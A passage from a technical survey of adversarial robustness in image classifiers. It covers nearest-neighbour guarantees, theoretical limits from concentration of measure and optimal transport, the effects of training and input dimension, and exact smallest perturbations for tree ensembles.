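The proof uses the half-gap argument again. A perturbed input is at most $\epsilon + \delta$ from an example of its own class and at least $2\tau - \epsilon$ from the other classes. If the classes are 2 apart and the perturbation budget is 0.5, it is enough for each clean input to have a training example of its own class within a distance of 1.

The paper compares nearest neighbour with an idealized form of adversarial training, which guarantees correct answers only within $\tau$ of each training example. This learner needs $\delta \leq \tau - \epsilon$, half the spacing that nearest neighbour allows. For two parallel flat surfaces of dimension $m$, it needs at least $2^{m/2}$ times as many examples as nearest neighbour, or about 1,000 times as many when $m = 20$. This overstates the difference between nearest neighbour and real networks, which may also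 be correct farther than $\tau$ from the training examples.

In an experiment with data on two parallel planes, a nearest-neighbour classifier made no errors under attack with 450 training examples, while an adversarially trained network was still vulnerable with 6,498. Adding empty dimensions made the network more vulnerable but did not affect the nearest-neighbour classifier, whose cells around the training points extend far perpendicular to the planes.

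The two theorems do not conflict, because their assumptions differ. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri let the labels be random, while Khoury and Hadfield-Menell assume a gap between the classes and dense training data. The density assumption is hard to meet, since the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the surfaces.

### The r-optimal classifier and adversarial pruning

The Bayes classifier is the most accurate on unaltered inputs, but it may not be the most accurate under attack. Suppose a thin strip of class B runs through a wide region of class A. The Bayes classifier labels the strip B and everything else A. If the strip is narrower than the perturbation budget, an attacker can push every input inside it across a border, and can push nearby A inputs into it. A classifier that labels everything A misclassifies the strip, but an attacker cannot make it misclassify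 the A inputs nearby.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification*, define the $r$-optimal classifier as the one with the highest true robust accuracy at budget $r$. It is built from one region $S_j$ for each label $j$. The regions are at least $2r$ apart and maximise the probability that an input falls in the region of its own label. The classifier gives label $j$ to everything within $r$ of $S_j$.

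No classifier can do better, because any input a classifier robustly labels A must be at least $2r$ from any input it robustly labels B. On the line segment between two such inputs, the first stretch of length $r$ has label A and the last has label B, so the stretches cannot overlap. When $r = 0$, the construction gives the Bayes classifier.

Adversarial pruning approximates this with real data. It deletes as few training examples as possible so that any two remaining examples with different labels are at least $2r$ apart, then trains the classifier on what remains. A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier trained this way has a guaranteed radius of at least $r$ at every remaining example. For two classes, a standard matching algorithm finds the smallest set to delete. For three or more classes, the problem is NP-hard, but an approximate solution still enforces the separation.

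Yang and colleagues tested pruning on nine two-class datasets with features scaled from 0 to 1 and $r$ = 0.3 in L-infinity. The exact smallest perturbation for 1-nearest-neighbour grew on average by a factor of 1.2 to 4.7, depending on the dataset. On digits 1 and 7 the factor was 1.4.

Adversarial training, which adds perturbed copies of the training examples with their original labels, reduced the distance on eight of the nine datasets. This is probably because each copy lies closer to the opposite class, which narrows the gap that protects a nearest-neighbour classifier.

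The factors cover only correctly classified inputs, so they leave out any accuracy lost by deleting examples. Yang and colleagues compressed each image to 25 features, and the attacker perturbed those features instead of the pixels.

On every dataset, pruning did at least as well as an earlier method by Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri, which also keeps all the examples whose labels clearly agree with their surroundings. In their own tests, this method clearly helped on two datasets with few features, but at small budgets it slightly reduced accuracy on digits 1 and 7. The digit dataset had 784 pixels per image and only 2,000 training examples.

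### Optimal rates

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, worked out how much error remains unavoidable for any method. They measure error under an L2 attack of size $r$, minus the Bayes classifier's ordinary error. Two numbers describe the data. The smoothness $\beta$ limits how abruptly the label probabilities change between nearby inputs, and $\alpha$ is larger when fewer inputs have nearly even odds. With equal smoothness in every direction and $\alpha\beta < 1$, the best achievable worst-case excess error is of order

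$$n^{-\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{2\beta+d}} + r^{\frac{\beta(1+\alpha)}{\beta+1}}.$$

More training data reduce only the first term. The second remains even for someone who knows the true probabilities, because the attacker can move inputs near the boundary between the classes across it. Up to a constant, the second term is $r^{3/4}$ when $\beta$ = 1 and $\alpha$ = 1/2, or about 0.03 for a budget of $r$ = 0.01.

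Their method reaches this rate by fitting polynomials to the labels inside small cells. In this example the cells must be at least of order $\sqrt{r}$ wide, which is 0.1 for the same budget. Averaging over an area much wider than the attack keeps chance clusters of labels from creating extra boundaries, as a vote among many neighbours does in $k$-nearest-neighbour, but it also blurs real detail. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for a range of budgets with $\beta \leq 1$, no classifier can have both the best ordinary rate and the best rate under attack.

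### Comparison with adversarially trained networks

Hagai and Weiss make the strongest experimental case for nearest neighbours. They formed 135 two-class problems, 45 each from CIFAR-10, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and compared 1-nearest-neighbour with networks trained by TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalizes both errors on unaltered images and changes in the predicted label under perturbations within the budget.

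They trained most of the networks against L-infinity attacks, with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. They also tested an L2 budget of 1.74, the length of a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255. The average accuracies on the CIFAR-10 problems, in per cent, were as follows.

| Images and attack | 1-nearest-neighbour | TRADES, recommended settings | TRADES, tuned for each problem |
|---|---|---|---|
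| Test, unaltered | 75.1 | 95.2 | 92.7 |
| Training, L-infinity | 100 | 61.6 | 74.6 |
| Test, L-infinity | 58.8 | 58.5 | 73.4 |
| Training, L2 | 100 | 14.4 | 29.3 |
| Test, L2 | 53.0 | 14.1 | 27.9 |

The perfect scores on training images show that the classes are well separated: no two training images with different labels in the same problem can be closer than 3.48. They are weak evidence of how the classifier performs on new images, because the training data are too sparse. Even without an attack, 1-nearest-neighbour misclassifies a quarter of the test images, while guessing would misclassify half.

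The advantage disappears on test images at the budget used in training. Nearest neighbours tie with the network that uses the recommended settings and trail the tuned one by almost 15 percentage points. About 78% of the images that 1-nearest-neighbour classifies correctly survive the attack, compared with 79% for the tuned network, so the difference in clean accuracy explains nearly all of the gap between those two.

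Under the L2 attack, 1-nearest-neighbour does keep a large advantage on test images, although it is much less accurate than the networks without an attack. Including L2 attacks in training barely helped the networks, which reached 28.6%. This L2 budget is severe, since it allows every perturbation in the L-infinity budget and many others. It is about 3.5 times the L2 budget of 0.5 used by RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models.

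The MNIST results also favour 1-nearest-neighbour overall, but two of them are inconsistent. The classifier's reported test accuracy is 79.4% at an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and 85.4% at an L2 budget of 8.4. This L2 budget allows every perturbation that the L-infinity budget allows, so exact accuracy on the same images cannot be higher under the L2 budget.

The L2 figure also fits badly with the 2019 computation for zeros and eights, where the smallest perturbation averaged at most 2.49. If both groups scaled pixels from 0 to 1, an average that low means that at most 30% of those images could withstand a change of 8.4.

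Hagai and Weiss also tested 69 models from RobustBench, all trained on the full ten-class CIFAR-10 against L-infinity attacks. 1-nearest-neighbour beat almost all of them under L2 attack, and under L-infinity attack on training images. This comparison does not cover L-infinity attacks on test images, where the best of these models exceed 70% accuracy. Hagai and Weiss do not recommend using nearest neighbours on pixels to classify images, because the accuracy is too low.

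Zhang and colleagues used three measurements from each of 569 breast tumours to separate benign cases from malignant ones. The two nearest-neighbour methods had higher error than the other three methods at every L2 budget from 0 to 0.08, even though data with few features should suit nearest neighbours better. Averaged over those budgets, error was 8.9% for nearest neighbours with adversarial pruning, 9.6% for the earlier robust version, 6.8% and 7.0% for two adversarially trained networks, and 6.4% for the polynomial method.

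Khoury and Hadfield-Menell offer a different argument for nearest neighbours. They attacked the classifier directly on MNIST by moving each digit away from neighbours of its own class and towards neighbours of other classes. The attack worked, but the altered digits began to look like the target class. Some of these errors may therefore not be adversarial examples in the strict sense. (They also tried examples made for networks, but those measure transfer.)

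### Nearest neighbours in a network's feature space

The low accuracy on images comes largely from comparing raw pixels, so one remedy is to compare a network's features instead. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) does this at every layer. For each input, the classifier finds the training examples with the most similar representations in each layer and counts how many have labels that disagree with the prediction. It compares that count with counts from a held-out set to produce a credibility score.

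They reasoned that an adversarial example's nearest neighbours would belong to its true class in the early layers and to the wrong class in the later ones, so disagreement between layers should reveal it. In their tests, examples from existing attacks had low credibility, and attacks designed for the new classifier often had to change what the image showed.

Sitawarin and Wagner defeated the deep k-nearest neighbours defence within a year with a better attack. They replaced the hard cutoff that decides which neighbours vote with a smooth function of distance, which let them follow gradients through the network to move an image's representation towards training examples of the wrong class.

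On MNIST with 75 neighbours, the classifier was 98.8% accurate on unaltered images. At an L-infinity budget of 0.2, accuracy fell to 88.9% under the attack Papernot and McDaniel used and to 17.4% under the new one. An L2 version reduced accuracy to zero with an average change of 2.2. A few of the altered digits had become ambiguous to a person.

Sitawarin and Wagner found that a credibility threshold strict enough to catch their attacks would also reject many ordinary images. Adversarial examples that stop just across the boundary have very low credibility scores, averaging 0.05 compared with 0.66 for unaltered images. But an attacker who uses more of the allowed perturbation can push the example further past the boundary, and a stronger L2 attack raised the average to 0.38.

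Later attacks refined the approach. *AdvKnn* (2019) estimates gradients with a differentiable approximation of the neighbours' votes, and *ASK* (2021) introduces a loss designed to work even if the attacker doesn't know which layers the classifier searches or how many neighbours vote.

The half-gap guarantee still holds in feature space, but it covers changes to the representation, while the attacker's budget limits changes to the pixels. If a layer can stretch distances by up to a factor of 50, a guaranteed radius of 1 in feature space guarantees a radius of only 0.02 in pixel space. Ordinary training does not constrain this factor.

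Sitawarin and Wagner's L2 attack needed an average perturbation of 6.6 to fool nearest-neighbour classifiers on raw pixels, three times as much as in feature space. That comparison probably overstates how robust the classifiers are on raw pixels, since the exact method later found perturbations averaging 1.5 for classifiers that use a single neighbour.

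## Theorems about all classifiers and theorems about trained networks

Tsipras and colleagues proved that no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust on an artificial problem with one strong feature and many weak ones. In 2018, several groups used high-dimensional geometry to prove limits on robustness for much wider families of data. If real images belong to one of those families, changing the model class cannot remove adversarial examples.

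### Concentration of measure

The squares of the coordinates of a point on a sphere of radius 1 in $n$ dimensions add up to 1, so a typical coordinate of a random point has a size of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.045 when $n$ = 500. The points whose first coordinate is zero divide the sphere into two halves, and nearly every other point lies close to this boundary because its first coordinate is small. When $n$ = 500, one half of the sphere, together with everything within 0.1 of it, covers about 99% of the surface, compared with 55% in three dimensions.

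The isoperimetric inequality extends this result to sets of any shape. Among sets that cover half the sphere, a half sphere gains the least area when one adds every point within a given distance. In 500 dimensions, at least about 99% of all points therefore lie within 0.1 of any region that covers half the sphere, even one made of scattered fragments.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that, for smaller regions, round caps grow most slowly. A cap that covers 1% of the sphere begins where the first coordinate is $2.33/\sqrt{n}$, which in 500 dimensions is only about 0.10 from a typical point. This effect, called concentration of measure, limits robustness when the region is the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong.

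### Limits for every classifier

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Spheres*, studied two classes of points, one on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre. If a classifier has accuracy $p$ on the inner sphere, the average distance from a point there to the nearest error is at most of order

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability $p$. In 500 dimensions, this is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and still only 0.21 for one error in a million. Two random points on the inner sphere are about 1.4 apart.

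The theorem applies only to classifiers that make some errors. A classifier that checks whether a point's distance from the origin exceeds 1.15 makes none, and it withstands any L2 perturbation shorter than 0.15. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a way to learn a near-perfect robust classifier for this problem from a modest number of examples. Nearest-neighbour classification fails on the outer sphere because a point there is usually closer to points on the inner sphere than to other outer points.

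Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, obtained a limit that also covers perfect classifiers, by assuming that each class is spread out. Suppose a classifier assigns some label to at most half of the sphere. The rest covers at least half, so nearly every point lies within a short distance $\epsilon$ of it, and the safe area that remains is tiny. If the class is nowhere more than $V$ times as dense as a uniform distribution, its share of examples in the safe area is at most $V$ times the area's share of the sphere. A random example of that class is therefore misclassified or has an adversarial example within $\epsilon$ with probability at least

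$$1 - V\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}}\; e^{-(n-1)\epsilon^2/2}.$$

Images with pixel values between 0 and 1 fill a cube instead of a sphere. For L2 attacks on the cube, the corresponding probability is

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\epsilon^2}}{2\pi\epsilon},$$

where $U$ is the highest density of the class. (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, corrected the exponent in the printed theorem.) When $U = 1$, a perturbation of length 1 is enough for over 99% of images, however many pixels they have.

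But $U = 1$ describes static, in which every pixel is random and independent of the others. If a class used only half of each pixel's range, $U$ would be at least $2^n$. For the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the guarantee would apply only to perturbations with an L2 length of about 26 or more, while RobustBench uses an L2 budget of 0.5. The same formula holds for L-infinity attacks, but the guaranteed probability is negative at a budget of 8/255, even for static.

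Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth function turns random Gaussian vectors with $d$ entries into images. If this function stretches distances by at most a factor $L$, and the classifier assigns no label to more than half of the images, then at least 83% of images have a perturbation of length $2L$ or less that changes the classifier's answer. If $L = 1$ and the images are scaled to the same average length as the Gaussian vectors, about $\sqrt{d}$, a perturbation of length 2 is about 20% of the average image's length when $d$ = 100 and 2% when $d$ = 10,000.

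The theorem also predicts that perturbations transfer between classifiers. If two classifiers disagree on a small fraction $\delta$ of images, then for at least a fraction $0.83 - 2\delta$ of images, some perturbation of that length fools both, provided no label applies to nearly half of all images.

The smoothness assumption is doubtful. A smooth function of a single Gaussian that produces cats and dogs also produces blends halfway between them, so there is little gap between the classes. Fawzi and colleagues themselves point out that if human vision is robust, natural images cannot come from a very smooth function of a high-dimensional Gaussian.

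The bound also allows far more robustness than networks achieve. With a generator fitted to CIFAR-10, it implies that a perturbation of 10% of an image's norm is enough to fool any classifier on a quarter of the images. A perturbation of 0.2% was enough for an adversarially trained network, and 0.02% for an ordinary one. Even if the assumption holds, the bound explains little of the networks' vulnerability.

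### Do images meet the assumptions?

Gilmer and colleagues checked their idea on MNIST by constructing a region that contains 1% of the digits but lies at an average L2 distance of 6.59 from a random digit. For an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% error, the average distance to the nearest error was 1.3, so errors on this data could be five times as far away.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) turned this check into a general method for finding error regions that grow as little as possible when expanded by the attacker's budget. With a better search, *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found that a classifier could have as little as 6.3% error under attack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, compared with the previous estimate of 18.1%. The paper concludes that concentration of measure is not an important cause of vulnerability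 on these benchmarks, but it leaves open whether anyone could learn such a classifier.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, worked out what data must look like for a robust classifier to exist. If a classifier has an error of at most $\delta$ under L2 attacks of size $\epsilon$, at least one class must have a fraction $1-\delta$ of its examples in a region whose volume is at most of order $e^{-n\epsilon}$, where $n$ is the input dimension. This is because robustly classified examples lie at least $\epsilon$ inside the region with their label, and in high dimensions nearly all of a region's volume is near its surface. Removing an outer layer 0.01 thick from a ball of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions leaves less than a ten-trillionth of its volume.

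A small volume is not enough, because two classes could occupy the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore also require the classes to be separated, with at most a share $\gamma$ of each class lying within $2\epsilon$ of the regions where the other classes are concentrated. Some classifier then has an error of at most $\delta+\gamma$ under attack. This doesn't contradict Shafahi and colleagues, because such concentrated classes have a very high maximum density, which makes the earlier guarantee trivial. *Concave Certificates* (2026) gives a related condition that is both necessary and sufficient for the robustness of one particular classifier.

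Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how concentrated real images are. They enclosed each class of three image collections in a box aligned with the directions in which the class varies most, and wrote the box's volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$. For photographs of vegetable seeds, the average $\lambda$ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96. With these values and realistic attack sizes, the cube formula gave a negative guaranteed probability. The estimates are rough because computing a volume required adding many altered copies of each image, but the guarantee fails by a very wide margin.

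### Distances between classes

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, avoided assumptions about the shape of the data. Suppose an image of a three and an image of a seven are at most $2\epsilon$ apart. The attacker can move both to the same point, where any classifier gets one of them wrong. The smallest number of errors any classifier can make on a set of threes and sevens is therefore the largest number of such pairs that can be formed using each image at most once. For example, if 400 pairs can be formed from 2,000 threes and 2,000 sevens, any classifier makes at least 400 errors on the 4,000 images, or 10%.

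For whole distributions, the pairing becomes an optimal-transport problem, in which one class is moved onto the other with as little of it as possible moving farther than $2\epsilon$. If the two classes are equally common and $C$ is the smallest fraction that must move farther than $2\epsilon$, the lowest possible error is exactly $(1-C)/2$.

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the lowest possible error under attack for classes 3 and 7 of three datasets. Under L-infinity attack on CIFAR-10, it was zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, it was zero almost up to 0.5, where the attacker can turn every image grey. Under L2 attack, adversarially trained networks had more error than this minimum, and the gap was largest on CIFAR-10. The two CIFAR-10 classes were also farther apart in L2 than the two MNIST classes, although networks are much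 less robust on CIFAR-10.

Later papers generalized the method. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) derives further bounds from optimal transport, and *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023) extends the calculation to more than two classes.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest L-infinity distance between any two images with different labels in each of several datasets. These included SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Restricted ImageNet (larger photographs from some of ImageNet's classes).

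| Dataset | Twice the usual budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

An attacker can make two images indistinguishable only if the distance between them is at most twice the budget, and every distance in the table is larger than that. Yang and colleagues first removed a few duplicates with conflicting labels and some very noisy images, including three of the 73,257 training images in SVHN. On MNIST, the classes would remain distinguishable even at a budget of 0.3.

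They also proved that if every possible input of one class is at least $2r$ from every possible input of another, a perfectly accurate classifier with robustness $r$ exists. It assigns each input to the closest class. The argument is the same as for the guaranteed radius of nearest neighbours, except that this classifier uses every possible input of each class rather than a sample.

Image data therefore do not force classifiers to be vulnerable at the usual perturbation budgets, as far as these samples can show. A larger collection might contain closer pairs, but they would have to be common to matter much. The measurements are weaker evidence that anyone can learn a robust classifier. In a high-dimensional space, a limited number of images will usually be far apart whatever their labels, so the distances between them don't show where the boundary between classes lies.

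### The data and computation needed for robustness

*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) mentions an extreme case in which a robust classifier exists but no one could learn it. The data consist of exponentially many inputs, all far apart, with arbitrary labels. Every labelling has a robust classifier, but a learner can't infer anything about the remaining labels from those in the training set.

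Schmidt and colleagues analyzed a less extreme problem in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018). The two classes are Gaussian with means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, and the learner must estimate $\mu$ from examples. Bhagoji and colleagues later derived the lowest possible error for any number of examples. Suppose there are 10,000 features, the noise in each has standard deviation 1, and the entries of $\mu$ are random with standard deviation 0.17. By their formula, a single training example is enough for an error of about 0.2% on unaltered inputs.

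Under an L-infinity attack with a budget of $\epsilon = 0.1$, no method can classify much better than chance after one training example. With ten examples, error under attack can fall below 1%, and a learner who knew $\mu$ would almost never be wrong. The attacker can cancel any feature whose estimated mean is smaller than the budget. After one example, the best estimates are shrunk so far toward zero that nearly all fall below 0.1, although many true means are larger. In the range that Schmidt and colleagues studied, the number of examples needed grows roughly as $\epsilon^2 d$, where $d$ is the number of features.

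Experiments with real networks also point to a shortage of data. Yang and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks were much more robust on training images than on test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random units during training to limit overfitting, narrowed the gap.

Computation can be an obstacle even with plenty of data. Bhagoji and colleagues cite a result by Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (*Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints*, 2018) that for some classification tasks, no efficient algorithm can learn a robust classifier in the statistical query model. In that model, the algorithm can query only approximate averages over the data, not individual examples. The result does not prove that classifying photographs is one of these tasks. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* describes an algorithm that learns robust linear classifiers. It also describes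 an obstacle to extending the algorithm's technique to broader classes.

The number of parameters may matter too. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) argues that stable classifiers need more parameters than they need to fit the training data. It builds on a 2021 regression theorem by Bubeck and Sellke, which assumes that the data distribution has the concentration property described above for spheres.

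### Random weights and input dimension

Other theorems apply only to neural networks, and many of them concern the gradients of networks with random weights. A single linear unit can illustrate these. Suppose the unit has $d$ inputs of typical size 1 and random weights with standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$, a common choice that keeps the output near 1. The L1 norm of the weights is then about $0.8\sqrt{d}$, so by the dual-norm formula for linear models, an L-infinity perturbation of about $1.25/\sqrt{d}$ can cancel the output. This is 0.045 for an MNIST digit but only 0.003 for a 224 by 224 pixel colour photograph, less than one step on the 0–255 scale.

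Simon-Gabriel and colleagues studied this effect in deep networks in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks Increases with Input Dimension* (2018). According to Shafahi and colleagues, the paper showed that the Lipschitz constant of untrained networks with random weights (the fastest rate at which the output can change) becomes large in high dimensions.

Daniely and Shacham then proved a result about adversarial examples themselves in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), where "most" refers to a random choice of weights. (A ReLU unit passes positive inputs through unchanged and outputs zero otherwise.) More recent papers on convolutional networks include *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

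A network with random weights hasn't learned from data, so its vulnerability must come from its architecture and the scale of its weights. But training changes the weights, and these theorems don't show how much of the vulnerability remains after training.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the effect of dimension on trained networks by replacing each MNIST pixel with a square block of identical pixels. They proved that doubling an image's width and height this way doubles the L2 perturbation that the best possible classifier can withstand, so the best possible robustness stays the same relative to the size of the image. Ordinarily trained networks still became far more vulnerable as the images grew. The robustness of adversarially trained networks roughly doubled with each doubling of the width, as the theorem predicts for the best classifier. The extra vulnerability of the ordinary networks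 must therefore come from how they were built and trained.

On more natural images, adversarial training did not remove the effect. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank large photographs to several sizes and trained separate networks on each size. At 64 by 64 pixels, a mean squared change of 0.00024 per pixel value was enough to fool an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a convolutional network, on 90% of the seed photographs. At 400 by 400, 0.00004 was enough. The total L2 length of the perturbation grew from about 1.7 to 4.6, but the length of the images grew about sixfold. The researchers leave open whether the data or the networks cause this trend.

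### Training that ends in a fragile network

The concentric spheres also provide a case where one can inspect exactly what training does. Gilmer and colleagues used a network that squares learned weighted sums of the inputs and adds them up. After a suitable rotation of the input to coordinates $z_i$, its decision boundary is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i z_i^2 = 1.$$

The network makes no errors if and only if every $\alpha_i$ lies between $1/1.3^2$, about 0.59, and 1. If they all equal 0.76, the boundary is a sphere of radius 1.15, halfway between the classes.

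With 50 million training points in 500 dimensions, the network learned a perfect boundary. With one million, it made no errors on 20 million random test points, but 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the permitted range. On a random point, the effects of coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out, but an attacker can move the point towards a direction whose coefficient is wrong.

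Gilmer and colleagues then started ordinary training from a perfect network, with no adversarial examples. The average loss continued to fall, because the network could still become more confident on typical points, but adversarial examples appeared within 1,000 steps.

Another mechanism involves directions in which the training data do not vary. Each gradient step adds a combination of training inputs to a first-layer weight vector. Any part of the vector perpendicular to all those inputs therefore keeps its random starting value, unless weight decay shrinks it. That part has no effect on ordinary data, but an attacker can exploit it by perturbing inputs along these directions. This may be why the network that Khoury and Hadfield-Menell trained on two planes became more vulnerable when they added empty dimensions. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional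 Linear Subspaces* (2023) addresses data of this kind.

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir state a broader conclusion in the title of *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022). Such convergence is an example of implicit bias, the tendency of training to favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) studies whether ordinary training produces robust solutions in the limit of very wide networks.

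### Support for the three explanations

The theorems that cover every classifier would strongly support a data-level explanation if images satisfied their assumptions, but the measurements suggest that images do not at the usual perturbation budgets. The sample-size results offer a more plausible data-level explanation, that there are too few examples available for any model class to learn robustly. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe are also compatible with the measured gaps between image classes, because a dataset can allow a robust classifier and still contain fragile patterns that models tend to rely on after ordinary training.

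The theorems about random weights support an architecture-specific explanation, but only for networks before training. The experiments on concentric spheres are the clearest evidence here for a training-level explanation, because the network could represent a perfect boundary but training produced a fragile one. But separating spheres is much simpler than classifying photographs, and more training data fixed the failure, so the amount of data mattered as well as the training method.

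## Exact smallest perturbations for tree ensembles

A tree ensemble's score changes only at the thresholds its trees test, so its gradient is zero everywhere else, even when an input lies very close to a threshold.

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.499, and 60 of an ensemble's 100 trees split on that pixel at 0.5. Each of those 60 trees adds 0.1 to the score if the pixel is below 0.5 and subtracts 0.1 otherwise. The other 40 trees contribute −1 in total, so the score is 5. Raising the pixel by 0.001 changes the score to −7 and flips the label. In a linear model, such a small change to one pixel would have a correspondingly small effect. An ensemble's trees are trained on the same data, so many of them can split near the same value, and one tiny change can then change all their outputs.

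### A mixed-integer program for trees

*Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph, 2016) gives a way to compute the smallest perturbation exactly. The method works because only a few values of each feature matter. If the trees split a feature at 1 and 2, every value between those thresholds leads to the same leaves, so an attacker who needs a value in that interval needs only to move the feature to the nearest edge.

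Their example is a single tree with two features. The tree first tests whether $x_0 < 2$. If so, it next tests whether $x_0 < 1$. Otherwise, it next tests whether $x_1 < 1$. A negative score gives one label, and a zero or positive score gives the other. The input is $x_0 = 0$, $x_1 = 3$.

| Leaf | Inputs that reach it | Score | Change needed from (0, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $x_0 < 1$ | −2 | None |
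| 2 | $1 \leq x_0 < 2$ | 1 | Raise $x_0$ by 1 |
| 3 | $x_0 \geq 2$, $x_1 < 1$ | −1 | Raise $x_0$ by 2, lower $x_1$ by just over 2 |
| 4 | $x_0 \geq 2$, $x_1 \geq 1$ | 2 | Raise $x_0$ by 2 |

The program has a variable for each test, equal to 1 if the test is true and 0 if it is false: $p_0$ for $x_0 < 2$, $p_1$ for $x_0 < 1$ and $p_2$ for $x_1 < 1$. It also has a variable $l_i$ for each leaf, equal to 1 for the leaf that the input reaches. For an L2 attack, the solver minimizes the squared length of the perturbation,

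$$4 - 3p_0 - p_1 + 4p_2,$$

subject to

$$
\begin{aligned}
&p_1 \leq p_0, \qquad l_1 + l_2 + l_3 + l_4 = 1,\\
&l_1 + l_2 = p_0 = 1 - (l_3 + l_4),\\
&l_1 \leq p_1 \leq 1 - l_2, \qquad l_3 \leq p_2 \leq 1 - l_4,\\
&-2l_1 + l_2 - l_3 + 2l_4 \geq 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

The first constraint holds because a number below 1 is also below 2. The next constraints select a single leaf and make it agree with the tests on its path. The last one requires the new label. The solution is leaf 2, where $p_0 = 1$, $p_1 = p_2 = 0$ and the squared length is 1, so the attacker raises $x_0$ to 1.

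Four leaves can be compared without a solver. In an ensemble, however, each tree has its own leaf variables while all the trees share the test variables, so the chosen leaves must be compatible with a single input. The last constraint then sums the leaf values across all the trees. For L-infinity attacks, the solver minimizes one extra variable that must be at least as large as the change in each feature.

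Kantchelian and colleagues also proved that even finding any input with a positive score is NP-complete. Their proof converts 3-SAT into a tree ensemble. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where a typical clause is "A or not B or C". Each logical variable becomes a feature that counts as true above 0.5. Each of the $m$ clauses becomes a tree that outputs 1 if the features satisfy the clause and $-m$ otherwise. The ensemble's score, the sum of these outputs, is $m$ if every clause holds and at most −1 otherwise.

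Therefore, no algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time unless P = NP. The theorem does not prove that the search needs exponential time. It also covers only the worst case, so the search may be easier for the ensembles that ordinary training produces.

### Seven models on the same digits

Kantchelian and colleagues used this program to make one of the few direct comparisons of model classes. They trained seven models to distinguish MNIST twos from sixes and took 100 test images that all seven classified correctly. For each model, they then looked for the smallest perturbation of each image that changed the model's answer, measured in L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity.

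| Model | Test error | Search for the smallest perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 1.5% | Exact |
| 1,000 boosted trees | 0.25% | Exact |
| Random forest of 80 trees | 0.20% | Exact |
| Largest of 30 linear scores for each class | 0.20% | Exact |
| Neural network with three hidden layers | 0.25% | Approximate |
| Support vector machine, Gaussian (RBF) kernel | 0.25% | Approximate |

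The two tree ensembles were the most brittle in every norm. The support vector machine was apparently the hardest to fool. The neural network performed about as well as the model that takes the largest of several linear scores. The L1-penalized linear model was clearly weaker than the L2-penalized one because its weight is concentrated on a few pixels.

Kantchelian and colleagues attacked the network and the support vector machine with projected gradient descent in three norms and a search over individual pixels in L0. These attacks give only upper bounds on the smallest perturbation, so both models may be more fragile than they seem, and the network could even be more fragile than the trees. For the other models, exact measurements show that the trees were less robust than two linear classifiers and a model built from linear pieces.

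This contradicts the linearity hypothesis's prediction that sharply nonlinear models should resist attack. Linear behaviour is enough to make a model vulnerable, but a model can be vulnerable without it. The hypothesis could still be right about neural networks, and the support vector machine's result fits it. The experiment was also limited to two digits and one model of each kind, with settings chosen only for accuracy.

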